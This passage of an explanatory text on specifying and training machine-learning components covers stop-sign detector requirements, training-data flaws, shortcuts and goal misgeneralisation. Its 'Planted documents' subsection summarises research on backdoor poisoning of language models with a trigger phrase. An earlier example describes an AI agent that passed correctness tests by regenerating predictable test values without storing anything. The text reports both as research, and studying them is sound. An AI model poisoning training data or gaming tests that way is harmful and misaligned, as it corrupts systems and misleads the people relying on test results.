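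They then turn these limits into figures for the model. Assuming that errors tend to persist, they calculate that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of cases, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. Their final requirement is 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They explain the lower figure by safeguards elsewhere in the system and by validation results, but leave the full derivation to later work. Until someone supplies it, the requirement is only nominally traceable to the hazard, and nobody can check whether 0.889 is safe.

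### Three requirements and one score

Developers of object detectors usually report standard measures rather than the quantities in SR1 to SR3, and the choice of measure can change what is required. Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*. One said that customers don't understand the measures. Another gave the example of a program that looks for errors in a dataset in which 10% of the entries are wrong. If the program always answers "no error", it finds none of the errors but has an accuracy of 90%.

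For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose *mean average precision*. A detector attaches a confidence to each detection, and as engineers lower the threshold for accepting detections, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and mean average precision is the mean of that area over all object classes, here only stop signs. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps sufficiently with the box drawn by a labeller. Engineers measure the overlap by *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Paterson and colleagues treat mean average precision as combining SR1, SR2 and SR3, and write a single performance requirement that the model score at least 0.90.

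A detector can meet this requirement and still violate SR1. Suppose it finds 90% of the signs with no false detections and never reports the remaining 10%, however low the engineers set the confidence threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, where the precision-recall curve ends, so the area under the curve is 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. That meets the requirement, but the detector finds signs in only 90% of the frames, and SR1 requires 95%.

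A detector can also satisfy SR1 and SR2 but fail the new requirement. Suppose 100 frames in 10,000 contain a sign. The detector finds 95 of them and gives a false detection in 90 of the other 9,900 frames, which is within the 1% limit. Just over half of its detections are correct. If the false detections are spread evenly through the confidence ranking, average precision is about 0.49. An average precision of 0.90 is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting SR1 and SR2.

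The translation captures SR3 least well, because overlap in an image does not measure distance on a road. If a predicted box is 5% too narrow and 5% too short but otherwise well placed, its intersection over union is about 0.90, which is very good. But a car that judged distance from the size of that box would overestimate the distance to a sign 80 metres away by about 4 metres, more than three times the permitted error.

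Paterson and colleagues remark that a single value can rarely define safe performance, and AMLAS requires developers to justify, through expert review or simulation, that the model's requirements capture the intent of the component's requirements. To justify the figure of 0.90, they say, developers must show that all three safety requirements are satisfied. For SR3, they propose calculating distances from the video images and showing that boxes that fail the overlap test also violate the distance limit. But developers need to know the converse, that every box that violates the distance limit also fails the overlap test. The example of the detector that never finds 10% of the signs shows that a threshold of 0.90 cannot be justified for SR1. The simplest remedy would be to keep the three requirements and test each one separately, at the confidence setting the car will use.

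### Intent, environment and evaluation

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, offer a way to sort such failures. They write about AI agents that produce program code, but their distinctions carry over to learned components:

- The *requirement gap* lies between what stakeholders intend and what the recorded requirements say.
- The *model gap* lies between the environment that the developers assumed and the one in which the system operates.
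- The *evaluation gap* exists when a test accepts something that violates the recorded requirements, even under the assumed conditions.

In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a program for storing and retrieving data. The new version ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it stored nothing and instead regenerated the test's predictable values on request. There was a requirement gap because nobody had specified that the program must store what clients give it, and a model gap because real values are not predictable like those in the test.

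Requirement gaps can arise through omission, ambiguity, conflict or change. The two readings of SR1 are an example of ambiguity. The hedge that hides a sign until the last few metres belongs to the model gap. The detector with an average precision of exactly 0.90 belongs to the evaluation gap if SR1 remains the requirement and the score is only a test. If the developers replace SR1 with the score, the same failure belongs to the requirement gap, and further testing against the score will not reveal it.

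Krentsel and colleagues argue that developers can close only the evaluation gap, by a sound proof that the program meets its requirements in every situation the assumed environment allows. They argue that developers cannot certify that the requirement gap is closed, because people never state some of their intentions and discover others only when they see the system behave. Developers also cannot certify that a model of an open and changing world includes everything important. Both arguments apply to a detector at least as strongly as to a program. The claim that a proof can close the evaluation gap applies less well, because a proof needs a formal requirement and nobody has formally specified which images contain a stop sign.

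### Searching for obstacles

Krentsel and colleagues recommend using evidence from deployment to revise requirements and assumptions, but with cars it is better to find as many faults as possible before deployment. Bennaceur and colleagues demonstrate a method for this, called REAL, in simulated braking experiments. Engineers first break a goal such as "pedestrians can cross safely" into smaller goals and the domain assumptions they depend on. They then look for *obstacles*, which are conditions that can occur under the stated assumptions and prevent a goal from being met.

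The search uses a formal grammar that defines which combinations of pedestrian, weather and behaviour may occur. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios from the grammar and favours those in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes without cause. Engineers group the failures and name the obstacle behind each group, for example "pedestrian size too small" for the children the detector missed. They then choose whether to change the data, the model, the rest of the system, the requirement or the domain assumptions, and search again after each change.

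In the experiments, a larger model raised mean average precision from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late when pedestrians crossed at short distance. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute this to slower processing, 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. That explanation seems doubtful, because a car moving at 20 metres per second travels only about 3 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Whatever the cause, the better score did not secure the goal. Further training on 1,000 images of children reduced collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to none in normal weather. In a separate experiment, they changed only the controller, so that the car began to brake gently at 30% confidence and braked fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 in 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 26%.

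The requirements changed as well. After the experiments exposed unstated assumptions, Bennaceur and colleagues specified limits on visibility, thresholds for delay and confidence, and graded guarantees for braking when the detector is uncertain. Engineers could treat the stop-sign detector the same way. If all the missed frames belong to one sign, that is an obstacle to stopping, and once engineers have identified it, they can limit consecutive misses.

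The evidence for REAL is still limited. The experiments took place only in a simulator, involved no real stakeholders, and did not compare REAL with another way of working out requirements. The search also explores only the factors that somebody has put into the grammar, and in the reported experiments these did not include a pedestrian who falls or a dog that runs into the road.

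## Training data that omit or contradict the requirement

Developers can write sound requirements for a detector and still train it on data that omit or contradict them. Where the required output r(x) is clear, the data may leave t(x), the output that the labels train the detector to give, undetermined, or they may determine it wrongly. This can happen in at least seven ways. For most of them, it does little or no good to respond to a poor result by collecting more data with the same sensors, in the same places and under the same labelling instructions.

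### Situations missing from the data

An *omission* is a situation that the requirement covers but the training data leave out, or include too rarely for the model to learn from. Omissions can occur even if every label in the data is correct.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, found what looks like an omission in a stop-sign recogniser intended for all weather conditions. It missed 3.33% of the stop signs in images from a German traffic-sign collection. The images did not cover snow, and when Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow, the recogniser missed 32.6%. They ran a similar check on a model that marks railway track in pictures taken from the front of trains and trams. Its test images included sunny, rainy and cloudy weather but no fog. Adding artificial fog reduced the model's mean intersection over union from 57.68% to 43.87%.

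Sahu and Carlan wanted to improve test sets, and their experiment does not prove that missing training images caused the extra errors. Snow hides parts of a sign, so even a recogniser trained on snowy images would probably miss more signs than usual. Artificial snow may also confuse a model in ways that real snow doesn't. Training a second recogniser with snowy images would have shown how many of the extra errors came from the missing images.

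Sahu and Carlan listed relevant conditions and objects and counted how many pairs of them occurred together in the railway images. The images covered 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.71%. But the list did not include fog, so the absence of fog from the images could not lower this percentage.

Even a careful team can produce omissions like these if its data requirements are vague or missing. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners, most of them from companies that build safety-critical systems. Six described missing requirements for data variety or missing criteria for completeness. One had agreed with colleagues to collect data "under varying weather conditions" but did not know what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.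 Ten interviews can't establish how common the problem is, but they show how a team could follow its instructions and still collect no photographs of snow.

More data of the same kind can help if the missing situation is merely rare. If 1 photograph in 100,000 shows a snow-covered stop sign, a million photographs will contain about ten, but they will contain none if the company photographs roads only in summer. Artificial data have the same limitation when a program generates them from existing recordings. In Banks and Ashmore's landing-detector example, developers record a limited number of landings and use such a program to produce more. Banks and Ashmore warn that this can amplify any bias in the recordings. They expect artificial data to be very useful for sensor failures, which are too dangerous to record in flight, but in that case the developers already know which situation is missing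 and create it deliberately.

### Rules that labellers and record keepers follow

A *labelling convention* is a rule that people follow when labelling examples. It causes a mismatch when it differs from what the designers intended. Unlike with an omission, the data include the situation but give it the wrong label.

The people who skipped faded stop signs were following such a rule. More photographs labelled under the same rule would only make the detector follow it more closely. Relabelling the existing photographs under a better rule would fix the problem.

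Hospital records contain conventions that are harder to notice. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of their release, using the records of 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. US hospitals with unusually high rates of return pay a penalty, because a high rate suggests poor care or premature release. But the label records only whether the patient came back, so a patient who dies at home within 30 days gets the same label as one who recovers. If a hospital wants to find patients whom it released too early, the label is wrong for some of the worst cases. Caruana and colleagues mention deaths at home as one reason age has little effect on the prediction, though they do not report how many there were.

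A recording convention can also affect the inputs. Caruana and colleagues studied a second dataset, of 14,199 pneumonia patients, in which 91% had a recorded heart rate of 0. In these records, 0 means that nobody measured the rate or that staff assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes most healthy adults. Caruana and colleagues discovered this only because their type of model let them plot risk against heart rate, and the graph had a strange shape. If a hospital connected such a model to a monitor that reported a patient's actual rate of 80, the model would receive a value that never occurred in training, although 80 was probably one of the most common actual heart rates among the patients in the dataset.

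### Costs in place of health

A *proxy label* is a recorded quantity that developers use as the training target in place of the quantity they care about. Unlike a poor labelling convention, a proxy label may be recorded accurately and in a way everyone agrees on.

The best-known case is a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at a large academic hospital. The program gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for a scheme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The score was meant to find people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the program to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year.

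Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients were sicker, with 4.8 chronic conditions on average compared with 3.8 for White patients. The program did not use race as an input. The disparity arose because Black patients cost the health system $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

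They also simulated a selection without the disparity by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Even if every entry in the accounts is correct, an accurate prediction of cost underestimates a group's illness when less money is spent on its members than on equally ill people in other groups. A larger dataset did not remove the disparity. The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions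 of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The developers had some reason to predict cost, since saving money is one aim of these schemes and Obermeyer and colleagues report that cost prediction was standard in the industry. But the schemes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care, so even a hospital concerned only with money would do better to predict avoidable costs.

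The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A hospital wants to help the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and it assumes that these are the sickest. Diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, so records may understate illness among people who have trouble getting an appointment. The new label probably brings t much closer to r without making them equal.

### Survival under existing care

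Developers can also record exactly the outcome they care about and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the outcome depended on what people were already doing. The pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues used came from a 1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Death was itself the outcome the doctors wanted to prevent, rather than a proxy for it.

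One of the project's programs learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. According to Caruana and colleagues, this treatment was so effective that asthmatic patients died less often than others.

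The decision about admission depends on one probability, and the records supply another:

- needed: Pr(death | patient x, sent home)
- recorded: Pr(death | patient x, given the usual care for such patients)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care, but 200 would die if sent home. A model trained on these records learns that 5% of asthmatic patients die, less than half the actual rate of 10.86% across the whole dataset. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would send these patients home. Every record is accurate, and so is the model's prediction of what happens under existing care. Learning this pattern would also improve the model's score on a test with other patients from the same hospitals. The most accurate of the five models that Caruana and colleagues compared on these data had learned the asthma pattern.

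The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes how the team asked the doctors about the rule. The doctors thought that the pattern was probably real and that intensive care probably explained it. Asthmatic patients probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Nobody seems to have measured how much each factor contributed, but this hardly matters for the decision about admission, because either way the records do not show what happens to asthmatic patients whom the hospital sends home.

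More records would only make the estimate of the same 5% more precise. To learn the missing probability, a hospital would have to send some asthmatic patients home and count the deaths. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, calls collecting such data unethical. A hospital that trusted the model would also produce these data, because it would send asthmatic patients home and some would die.

In the cost case, the labels also reflect how the health system already treats people. The manufacturer could correct much of that mismatch by choosing a different label, because its records included diagnoses as well as costs, but a different label can't recover an outcome that nobody observed.

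Someone therefore has to supply knowledge from outside the data. Caruana and colleagues use models that add up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so a doctor can set the contribution of asthma to zero or make it positive, but cannot work out from the data how positive it should be. Deleting asthma from the inputs may not be enough, because the records also include wheezing, and a model could relearn some of the pattern from that. The 1990s team could have repaired the asthma problem in their neural networks, which were their most accurate models. They chose not to use the networks on patients because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. Their worry was reasonable, since the later model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause.

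### One reading with two labels

Data are *inconsistent* when inputs that are the same or nearly the same have different labels, sometimes because people disagree about what they see. If three labellers are each right about an image 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, so collecting more labels for the same images would help a great deal.

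The problem is harder to fix in Banks and Ashmore's example of a smooth landing on a wet strip, because the labels are correct. The readings resemble those from flight because a smooth touchdown produces little vertical or horizontal acceleration, and stray reflections from the wet surface may make the laser altimeter show the aircraft high above the ground.

Suppose the developers have 100 recordings with nearly these readings, 70 from flight and 30 from landings. A model does best by answering "in the air" every time, which is wrong in 30 cases. With 10,000 recordings, the developers could estimate the share of landings more precisely, but the model would still be wrong about 30% of the time.

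Here r is not a function of x. The required output differs depending on whether the aircraft is flying or has touched down, but x is the same in both cases, so no model can satisfy the requirement. As with the computer in the zoo turnstile, the limit is what the machine can observe. An extra sensor can help because it changes x. Using the last few seconds of readings instead of those from a single moment might also separate the two cases.

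Planning for broken sensors might not reveal this problem. Banks and Ashmore think it reasonable to prepare for one input failing at a time, such as an altimeter that reads 100 feet while everything else indicates a landing, but not for three inputs failing together. The smooth wet landing makes three of the four inputs (all but the airspeed) misleading at once, even though the two accelerometers are working correctly.

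### Planted documents

The failures described so far were unintentional. *Tampering*, or data poisoning, means that someone deliberately adds or changes training examples to produce behaviour that the developers don't want. It is a particular concern for large language models because they learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing, much of it from public websites where anyone can publish.

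Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that the number of planted documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models get larger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, and to leave its behaviour otherwise unchanged. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using 100, 250 or 500 planted documents.

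According to Anthropic, 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably at any. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. That model had more than 20 times as much training text as the smallest, so if the effect depended on the percentage, it would have needed more than 5,000 documents to match the effect of 250 on the smallest. With 250 documents, the effect was about half as strong in the smallest model as in the others, but still far above the level at which Anthropic considers a model's text clearly degraded. Souly and colleagues found the same general pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

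The researchers also tested directly whether more clean data would weaken the attack. They trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the gibberish still appeared after about the same number of planted documents.

The study tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant more damaging ones, such as ignoring safety restrictions. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The study also does not show how many altered photographs it would take to corrupt a stop-sign detector.

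Tampering exposes a weakness in the disagreement rate d(h, r). If the phrase almost never occurs in ordinary operation, the rate can be close to zero, and a test on ordinary text will find nothing wrong, even though an attacker can trigger the failure by typing the phrase.

### Requirements that change after the data are frozen

Labels that were correct when they were collected can become wrong if the requirement changes. Suppose the stop-sign detector's requirement originally covered only roadside signs. The labellers correctly marked pictures of school buses "no stop sign", even when the bus had extended the stop sign that American school buses carry on a folding arm. The company then decides that the detector should report these signs as well. For every picture of a bus with its sign extended, r(x) is now "stop sign" but t(x) is still "no stop sign". The old test set has the same outdated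 labels, so correct detections of these signs would be counted as errors.

A change in the requirement is easy to confuse with a change in the environment. Heyn and colleagues note that a model can become "stale" when its surroundings change so much that it no longer performs acceptably. If a city replaces its stop signs with a new design, the requirement stays the same but the detector receives unfamiliar images, so recent photographs labelled under the old instructions would help. If the requirement itself changes, labelling new photographs under those instructions repeats the error.

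Obermeyer and colleagues did not study changing requirements, but one of their experiments gives an idea of how much such a change can matter. They trained three models in the same way on the same patients, and changed only the quantity that each model had to predict. They then looked at the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
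|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

If a hospital had commissioned the first model to find expensive patients and later decided to find sick ones instead, the patients selected by the old model would account for 10.5% of the chronic conditions. Retraining on the new label would raise this to 14.8%. The hospital could make the change without collecting new data, since its records already contained the diagnoses.

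The detector's makers can do the same if they kept their pictures of school buses and can find them. They would change the instructions, relabel those pictures in both the training and test sets, and retrain. If they discarded the pictures because buses seemed irrelevant at the time, their data now omit something the new requirement covers, and they have to take new pictures of buses.

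## Sound training data and the wrong rule

Correct labels don't guarantee that a model learns the right rule. Suppose the makers of the stop-sign detector have checked every label, so that the labelled answer t(x) matches the required answer r(x) for each image. The trained model h may still classify the training images correctly by relying on a pattern that has little to do with stop signs, and then make mistakes on the road when that pattern no longer holds.

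### Red, octagonal or a stop sign

Suppose every stop sign in the training photographs is red and octagonal, and nothing else in them is red or octagonal. A model could classify every photograph correctly by detecting red objects, by detecting octagons, by requiring both features, or by accepting either one.

| Rule | Red and octagonal | Neither | Red only | Octagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
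| Red | sign | no sign | sign | no sign |
| Octagonal | sign | no sign | no sign | sign |
| Both | sign | no sign | no sign | no sign |
| Either | sign | no sign | sign | sign |

All four rules have zero error on the training photographs and on test photographs from the same source, because both sets contain only examples from the first two columns. The car has to ignore a round red no-entry sign, which belongs to the third column, and stop at a stop sign that the sun has bleached white, which belongs to the fourth. Only the octagon rule gets both right, but it would also wrongly stop the car at an octagonal wall clock.

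More photographs of the same kind would only add to the first two columns. Finite data always fit many functions, and these photographs don't show that paint fades. People reject the colour rule because they know that from elsewhere. If the car never encountered anything from the last two columns, d(h, r) would be zero under all four rules, and the company would have no reason to care which one its model followed.

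*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a real experiment much like this one. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards for its actions rather than from labels. The researchers rewarded their agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the rewards made colour more important than shape, so the preference must have come from the model or the training algorithm. Researchers call such built-in preferences and assumptions, taken together, an *inductive bias*.

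### Shortcuts and underspecification

A *shortcut* is a rule that fits the training data by using a feature the requirement does not mention. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the shapes by location. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere. A rule based on shape would also have fitted the training images, as would one that counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

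*Underspecification* is the state in which one training procedure yields models that test equally well but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show that it can arise even in a simple model of an epidemic with two unknown quantities. One is β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and the other is D, the average number of days for which they remain infectious. At first almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

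β − 1/D

Early case counts therefore determine the growth rate, β − 1/D, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second. The fitting procedure could return either pair, depending on where its search begins. Doctors could find out which is right by measuring how long patients stay infectious, which is information the case counts don't contain.

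A shortcut is a fault in a particular model, whereas underspecification is a property of the training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a model scores better on the data by using the shortcut. They cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that wasn't in the picture, in which case a model needed the ink marks to get the best possible test score. We should expect every well-trained model to share that fault. An underspecified procedure could also return a model that scores as well without the fault, but nothing in training or testing makes that model more likely to be chosen.

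Engineers can look for underspecification by training several models with different random seeds and comparing their behavior. If the models behave differently, the procedure is underspecified. Agreement does not rule out underspecification, because a strong inductive bias can lead every run to the same wrong rule. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds, even though a preference for shape would have earned the same reward in training.

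### Recognising the hospital

The best-known shortcuts in medicine come from studies of chest X-rays published between 2018 and 2020. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

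They scored their models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that they trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from both places combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because the model could also use the difference between the two hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, gave 0.861. On images from Indiana, the model scored 0.815.

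A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. But most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the tokens would not have solved the problem.

Zech and colleagues then varied the correlation. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the model scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 5% at both, it scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on the Indiana images. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there had pneumonia labels, but the gap in the first case is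 too large to be due to chance.

Software extracted most of the labels in this study from radiologists' reports, and some labels were wrong. At Mount Sinai, the software counted a report as positive even if it mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Better labels would probably have reduced the difference between the hospitals but not removed it, because most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

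Early detectors for COVID-19 were a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) collected data the way the developers of several published detectors had. They took 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore separated the classes perfectly, even if every label was correct. The paper reports that the models trained on this data lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals.

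Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive image by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray*, a study from Lombardy, notes that most published detectors had used negative images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) repeat a report that some developers had, as a result, built classifiers that distinguished adults from children.

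Matching the sources more closely did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, and models trained on it also did much worse elsewhere. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes another attempt, in which researchers removed large age differences and traces of image processing, and cropped the images to the lungs. Their models still learned to use differences between the sources, and the researchers could only suggest what these were.

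### Equal scores and different behaviour

In these X-ray collections, the shortcut helped models fit the data. D'Amour and colleagues studied how much models can differ when their data, architecture and test score are the same. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. They also took a larger network already trained on a far bigger image collection and fine-tuned it 30 times, varying only the seed and the starting values of the new layer.

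They then gave every model *stress tests*, which check specific behaviours that an ordinary test set does not cover. Some use distorted versions of the ordinary test images. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. In the first four rows below, the figure in brackets is the standard deviation across models, in percentage points.

| | ResNet-50 | Larger pretrained network |
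|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy, pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Accuracy, ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Average disagreement between two models, ordinary test | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Average disagreement between two models, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The models scored almost the same on the ordinary test. The ResNet-50 scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images, and a model's ordinary score barely helped to predict its score on those images. A company that chose the model with the best ordinary score would have picked more or less at random among models that differed quite a lot in robustness.

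The last two rows estimate d(h₁, h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are two models from the same procedure. When two models disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. For the pretrained network on ObjectNet, that minimum is about 12.6%. The actual error rate was 48%, so the models shared many of their mistakes.

How much a model relies on a shortcut can vary with the random seed used in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between a model's preference for "she" or "he" with a given occupation and the share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. They found similar instability when they tested ten versions of a model that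 detects eye disease on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. For a model that classifies skin conditions, the differences between skin types were mostly consistent with chance.

These are historical results. BERT had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and none of these experiments can show how much today's models vary. Heyn and colleagues still described underspecification as a cause of poor robustness in 2025, but they relied on earlier work for this and took no new measurements. (Unexpected generalisation in recent language models comes up again in a later section.)

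### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn a wrong rule and follow it competently. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new environment, the agent still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than what the reward was for, so it earns little reward. The reward itself is correct, unlike the target in the hospital program, which predicted costs instead of health.

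Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

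The agent could have learned to go to the wall rather than to move right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent continued through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The training algorithm also includes a *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

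A success rate can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, the trained agent picked up a moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, not because it had partly learned to look for coins.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in a small share of the levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares helped more. This is less surprising given that an agent that ignores the coin now loses some reward. Suppose it still runs into about half of the moved coins by accident. With 2% of coins moved, it then misses the reward in about 1 level in 100. Training can correct this small loss, but there is no loss to correct if the coin never moves.

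The moved coins don't have to cover the whole level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins elsewhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on the location until the area was quite large.

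### Deciding which features should matter

The CoinRun result suggests that the most direct remedy is to add data that break the correlation. For the stop-sign detector, this means photographs of bleached stop signs and of red things that aren't stop signs. The engineers first have to recognise that colour is a problem. They can't learn this from the training set, where colour always predicts the right answer. They have to know what the detector is required to do when a stop sign isn't red or a red thing isn't a stop sign.

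Engineers often know when two things that usually occur together can occur separately. Those who worked with Heyn and colleagues on a detector for cooling faults in electric motors knew that a damaged fan can make a motor vibrate without overheating, so they required training examples of motors in that condition. *CoinRun* reports some success with an algorithm that continues to learn in levels where the coin has been moved, but receives no reward information there. The algorithm can learn from these levels that reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end are different goals, but not which one the designers wanted, so any preference between them has to come from its own assumptions.

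Another approach is to constrain the model so that it can't use the wrong feature. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in an image, could not have used location to tell stars from moons. The makers of the detector could convert every photograph to greyscale, which would prevent it from using the colour rule. But the detector would then lose colour information where it helps, and it could still mistake an octagonal clock for a stop sign.

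Whether a constraint lowers the test score depends on the kind of fault. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model predicting kidney injury from hospital records relied on the time of day. In a preliminary experiment, removing the time from the inputs left the test score unchanged. But in the pneumonia study, removing the correlation with the hospital reduced the score on familiar hospitals from 0.899 to 0.739, so a team that chooses models by that score would reject the better data.

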